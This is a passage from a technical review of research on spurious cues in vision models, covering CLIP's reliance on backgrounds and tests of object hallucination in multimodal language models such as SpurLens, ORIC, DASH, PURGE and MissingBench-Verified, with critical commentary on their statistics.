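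Training data also makes little difference in the fairest comparison, which is between four ViT-L/14 models with the same input size. The background's share is 15.7% for the models trained on the two filtered sets, 16.9% for LAION-2B and 17.1% for OpenAI's data. Agarwal and colleagues take such differences as evidence that curated data reduces reliance on backgrounds. But among the ViT-B/32 models, the DataComp model has a much higher background share than OpenAI's.

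The share of a model's errors caused by the background needs to be read alongside its accuracy. SigLIP 2 SO/14, for example, is one of the most accurate models on images with new backgrounds, but the background causes a larger share of its errors than it does for most other models.

### Small objects and new viewpoints

Shrinking the object and changing the viewpoint both cut accuracy roughly in half, but only shrinking the object makes background errors much more common. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, smaller objects lower accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raise the background's share of errors from 15.6% to 33.9%. New viewpoints lower accuracy to 26.1% but raise the background's share of errors only to 16.8%. In one example, CLIP recognises an elephant on a railway track but labels it a freight car when the elephant is smaller.

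This fits the finding on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet that backgrounds matter more when objects are small, but part of the increase may come from the heatmaps. The largest reduction is eightfold. If that refers to width, an object that filled a 224-pixel picture shrinks to 28 pixels, less than one 32-pixel patch of a ViT-B/32. The model's heatmap cannot outline anything that small, so it will overlap the background even if the model is using the object. This could help explain why the DataComp ViT-B/32 reaches 50.7%.

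Some of the accuracy lost when the viewpoint changes may come from poor images. The generator has to fill in sides of the object that the photograph doesn't show, and the people who rated the background edits did not rate the new views.

### What this means for CLIP's reliance on spurious cues

COVAR weakens the case that CounterAnimal's accuracy drops measure reliance on the background. But it includes no models trained on ImageNet labels, so it cannot show whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more than those models do. It also does not explain the low relative core sensitivity that Singla and colleagues found for CLIP in 2022 by adding noise to photographs.

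*From What to How* (2025) makes the missing comparison with a different test. It measures how well models separate pictures of a class from pictures that show only a misleading cue. The cues include 50 that Neuhaus and colleagues found. CLIP did better than linear classifiers on spurious visual cues, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. CLIP did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when a picture contained written words. Some of its errors thus come from the text side of the model rather than from backgrounds.

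Wang, Lin and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on how they sorted the animal photographs. They made pictures of nine kinds of object, gave each kind its own background colour in 80% of its pictures, and fine-tuned CLIP models on them. When the colours changed, models trained with CLIP's own objective did no better than models trained with ordinary labels, even if the captions named the background colour. This suggests that learning from captions does not by itself protect a model from spurious cues, and that any advantage CLIP has must come from something else, such as its training data.

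## Multimodal language models tested for reliance on spurious cues

Unlike a classifier, a multimodal language model can answer that an object isn't in the picture. Yes-or-no questions about a single object therefore let researchers distinguish two errors. The model can miss an object when its usual cue is absent, such as a tench (a freshwater fish) without reeds. It can also report an object that isn't there because the cue is present, an error called object hallucination.

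SpurLens, a method Hosseini and colleagues published in 2025, measures both errors on unaltered photographs. Like spuriosity rankings, it sorts photographs by cue strength, but it uses a language model to propose the cues.

### From a list of cues to two gaps

For each object, the method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that commonly appear in photographs of the object, including other objects and parts of the background.
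2. GPT-4 then answers questions that filter the list, such as whether the cue is part of the object. Other questions remove cues that software cannot locate, such as sunlight, or could mistake for the object.
3. OWLv2, a detector that searches for anything named in words, scores every photograph for each remaining cue.
4. The multimodal model answers whether the object is present in the K photographs with the highest scores and the K with the lowest. K is 50 or 100, and the question has three wordings.
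5. SpurLens keeps the cue with the largest difference between the two groups.

Perception accuracy (PA) is the share of "yes" answers on photographs that contain the object. The hallucination rate (HR) is the share of "yes" answers on photographs that do not. With s for the photographs with a strong cue and c for those with little or none, the two measures are

PA gap = PA_s − PA_c

HR gap = HR_s − HR_c

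On Hard ImageNet, for example, Llama 3.2 recognised 93.1% of objects when their strongest cue was present and 78.1% when it was absent, a PA gap of 15.0 points. On 100 ImageNet classes, LLaVA 1.6 reported absent objects in 18.4% of photographs with the cue and 1.0% of those without it, an HR gap of 17.4 points.

Those 100 classes are the ones in Spurious ImageNet. Hosseini and colleagues also used 79 of the 80 classes in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. To measure hallucination, they used 5,000 photographs from the other 99 classes for each ImageNet class, and photographs of related objects for each COCO class. The table gives average gaps in percentage points.

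| Model | Released | PA gap, Hard ImageNet | PA gap, 100 ImageNet classes | PA gap, COCO | HR gap, 100 ImageNet classes | HR gap, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 2024 | 13.2 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2024 | 15.0 | 17.7 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2024 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 |

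No model does best on every measure. Qwen3.5 has smaller gaps than Qwen2-VL on COCO but larger ones on ImageNet. GPT-4o-mini has the largest PA gap on COCO and one of the smallest HR gaps, perhaps because it is less likely to answer "yes". Even with the cue present, it recognised only 88.0% of COCO objects, while the other models recognised at least 95%.

The cues also differ between models. For tench, the largest PA gap ranges from 5.3 points for GPT-4o-mini to 22.0 for Llama 3.2, with reeds as the cue in both cases. The strongest cue was a net for Qwen2-VL and a fishing rod for LLaVA. Snow pants raised LLaVA's rate of reporting skis that weren't there by 65 points, while no proposed cue raised GPT-4o-mini's rate by more than 12.

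Hosseini and colleagues also tested GPT-5, released in 2025, on Hard ImageNet. Its gap was larger than GPT-4o-mini's for the gymnast's horizontal bar (22.7 points versus 10.7) but smaller for the space bar (15.3 points versus 42.0).

### The largest of many gaps

Keeping only the largest gap for each class makes the averages too high. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a class's photographs and is unaffected by any proposed cue. Its accuracy on two groups of 50 photographs will still typically differ by about 6 points, since √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.06. The largest of 16 such differences will average about 10.6 points if they are independent.

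Hosseini and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling each class's photographs 16 times and keeping the largest gap. They also tried the older Hard ImageNet ranking, which comes from the labelled neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The table shows average PA gaps on Hard ImageNet.

| Model | Best of the proposed cues | Best of 16 random orders | Neuron ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
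| Llama 3.2 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 9.1 | 6.3 |

For Qwen2-VL, the proposed cues barely beat chance, and even that small lead is doubtful because the filters may have left more than 16 cues per class. With 32 independent rankings, the largest gap expected by chance would be about 17% higher, at 6.2 points. The evidence is stronger on COCO, where the proposed cues gave gaps of 14.8 to 20.4 points for these four models, compared with 8.4 to 10.6 for random orders.

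Hosseini and colleagues conclude that SpurLens is more effective than the neuron ranking because it finds larger gaps. But SpurLens had many attempts per class to find a large gap, which biases its results upward, while the neuron ranking had only one. A single random ranking would have an average gap of about zero, so the neuron ranking's gaps of 5.8 to 12.1 points are good evidence that these models do worse on low-cue photographs. Choosing the cue on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would remove the bias from SpurLens.

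The differences in hallucination were smaller but still clear in a check that did not involve choosing cues. On the photographs in Spurious ImageNet, which show a cue but not the object, Qwen2-VL reported the object 9.5% of the time, Llama 3.2 11.0%, LLaVA 12.5% and GPT-4o-mini 3.2%. The rates were between 0.3% and 2.2% on randomly chosen ImageNet photographs.

### Pacifiers, gowns and other doubtful gaps

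The largest PA gaps for ImageNet, 40.0 to 75.3 points, are for the class baby pacifier, where "teething toy" is the strongest cue for all five models. The detector probably mistakes pacifiers for teething toys. If so, the photographs with low scores are those in which the pacifier is hard to see, and the gap measures the pacifier's visibility. This class alone contributes 0.7 points to Qwen2-VL's average gap of 6.7.

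Some answers counted as hallucinations may be correct. When the cue was a diploma, all five models reported an academic gown far more often, with gaps of 25.3 to 32.0 points. The photographs came from the other 99 classes, which include graduation cap, and people in graduation caps usually wear gowns. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so it does not record these gowns. Similar problems probably affect graduation cap (with a diploma as the cue), racket (a ball) and pole (a street). These four classes account for about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's average HR gap. Hosseini and colleagues excluded three COCO classes because of missing annotations, but kept all 100 ImageNet classes.

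People who checked the detector found it fairly reliable, agreeing with it on 92.5% of the highest- and lowest-ranked COCO photographs they examined and 89.4% of the ImageNet ones. For 20 object-cue pairs, the gaps based on human labels had a correlation of 0.988 with those from SpurLens. This check confirms that the photographs contain the named cue, but not that the object is equally visible with and without it.

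### The same questions for every model

In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested models without choosing a different cue for each one. They wrote 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs, half about objects that are present but unexpected and half about objects that are absent but expected. To find unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a picture, but not the picture, and asked whether a smaller object was likely to be there. They used CLIP to pick absent objects that suited the scene.

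GPT-5 recognised 70.9% of the unexpected objects and correctly rejected 88.6% of the absent ones. A 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6 did better on the unexpected objects (81.5%) but worse on the absent ones (67.6%). GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage, since the questions include objects that it had itself judged unlikely.

Unexpected objects also tend to be small, but size does not explain the whole effect. On POPE, an older test in which the objects usually fit the scene, GPT-5 recognised 94.3% of large objects and 78.2% of small ones. On the questions by Li and colleagues, it recognised 84.3% and 67.9%, about ten points lower for each size.

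### Removing the object

Hosseini and colleagues removed objects from photographs by dropping the patches that contained them, although SpurLens does not remove cues. On COCO, Qwen2-VL then wrongly reported that the object was present in 35.3% of photographs with a strong cue and 15.1% of those without. The figures were almost the same for Llama 3.2, and were 40.0% and 16.4% for LLaVA. The cue made a larger difference on COCO than on Hard ImageNet, where the rates without it were already high.

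Painting the object black instead of dropping its patches gave similar results on Hard ImageNet, although a black shape can reveal what was there. When asked if anything was wrong with a picture of a blacked-out howler monkey, Qwen2-VL mentioned the silhouette of an animal. When the patches were dropped, it described branches and leaves and reported nothing unusual.

*Causal-HalBench* (2025) uses image-editing software to break up combinations of objects that usually appear together. In a 2026 run, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on questions about the contextual objects fell from 78.2% on the original photographs to 73.1% on the edited ones. This 5.1-point drop is smaller than most of the PA gaps in SpurLens, which come from the most damaging cue for each class.

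### Proposed cues and learned features

Unlike Salient ImageNet, SpurLens starts with the names of cues, so it needs no labelling and can test any object that a detector can find. Its cues are also easy to interpret, but a model may not use them. For howler monkey, GPT-4 suggested rain, coconuts and bananas, and only the later comparison of answers can show whether such cues matter. Salient ImageNet's neuron labels cover cues that a model has learned, but only those of one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

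Using a different language model changes the proposed cues only moderately. About half of the cues that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 proposed were nearly identical to one of GPT-4's. Hosseini and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that GPT-4 introduces little bias, but it could equally mean that all three models overlook the same cues.

*DASH* shows how much such lists can miss. In one version, a language model wrote 50 descriptions per object of scenes that might mislead a model. The other version started with the same descriptions but adjusted the settings of an image generator to minimise

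L = −log p("yes") − log(1 − d)

Here p("yes") is the tested model's probability of reporting the object, and d is a detector's confidence that the object is there. The resulting pictures therefore tend to make the model report an object they don't show. Both versions then searched a web collection for similar real photographs.

Across 380 objects, the first version found 1,892 groups of photographs that misled the model PaliGemma, and the second found 3,895. The second also found cues that people would be unlikely to suggest, such as beads for leopards. The results are specific to the tested model, just as neuron labels are specific to a ResNet, but researchers can apply this approach to the model they want to study.

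### Warnings, descriptions and retraining

Hosseini and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by changing the question. They measured accuracy on Hard ImageNet and hallucination on Spurious ImageNet. These are the results for LLaVA 1.6:

| Prompt | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without the cue | Hallucination with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 91.4% | 85.2% | 12.5% |
| Majority vote over three wordings | 92.4% | 86.4% | 11.0% |
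| Warning about misleading backgrounds | 99.2% | 91.2% | 24.6% |
| Description of the picture first | 89.3% | 72.0% | 5.6% |
| Warning that names the strongest cue | 89.6% | 82.7% | 9.5% |

The general warning made LLaVA answer "yes" more often whether or not the object was there, and asking for a description first made it answer "yes" less often. Neither removed the difference between photographs with and without the cue. The majority vote slightly improved every measure.

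Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the problem begins in the model's image encoder. They trained simple classifiers on Qwen2-VL's image features and found gaps similar in size to the full model's. However, the classifiers were trained on Hard ImageNet photographs and could have learned the cues from them. The correlation between the classifiers' gaps in individual classes and the full model's was also only 0.25, which is weak evidence with 15 classes.

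Fine-tuning has had more success. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, researchers collected 124 kinds of spurious cue from GPT-4o's mistakes and wrote 11 multiple-choice questions for each. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly, and fine-tuning on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, even on kinds of cue missing from the training examples. Scores before fine-tuning were low partly because all the questions were based on mistakes.

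*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method called PURGE, one version of which finds cues much as SpurLens does. It trains a model to keep answering "yes" when the object appears without the cue, and to stop when the cue appears without the object. The training objective is

L = −(average of log p on the first group) + (2λ/β) × (average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) on the second)

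Here p is the probability of "yes", p₀ is the probability before retraining, and λ and β control the strength and shape of the penalty. On photographs with the cue but not the object, the hallucination rate fell from 56.0% to 19.8%. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of object and cue rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA 1.6 and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B.

These test photographs came from the same process as the training ones, but the improvement also appears on POPE. LLaVA recognised 96.2% of the objects present after retraining, up from 54.5%, so it had not just learned to say "no". However, the scores before retraining look low. Qwen3-VL-8B started at 79.1% on POPE in this study, whereas Li and colleagues measured 98% on a sample of 50 POPE questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from teaching the models to handle this type of question.

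Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on 600 training questions had a smaller effect in a study by Li and colleagues. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of correctly rejecting expected but absent objects rose from 84.7% to 89.8%, while its recognition of unexpected objects rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

### Missing parts and models from 2026

*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models released that year on a related problem. The researchers erased one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, from real photographs and asked the models whether the part was visible. The misleading cue is the rest of the object rather than its surroundings.

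The models answered correctly on 94–100% of the original photographs but on far fewer of the 452 edited ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at 70.1%, followed by Qwen3.8 Omni Flash at 60.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 54.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9%, and MiMo v2.6 Pro was lowest at 39.6%. People who did not know which photographs had been edited gave the right answer 97.6% of the time. All nine models missed the same 73 items.

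Telling the models that a detector had not found the part helped all of them, but 44–85% of their initial errors remained, depending on the model. Real detectors would not have helped much, since the best of three distinguished edited photographs from originals with an AUC of only 0.64. SpurLens uses one of the three, OWLv2, to find cues, and *DASH* uses it to confirm that objects are absent, although whole objects may be easier to detect than parts.

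Luo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B. It distinguished edited from original photographs better than the model's answers did, with an AUC of 0.89–0.94 compared with 0.82. The activations may therefore encode that the part is missing even when the model reports it. However, this test cannot rule out that the classifier was detecting traces of the editing.
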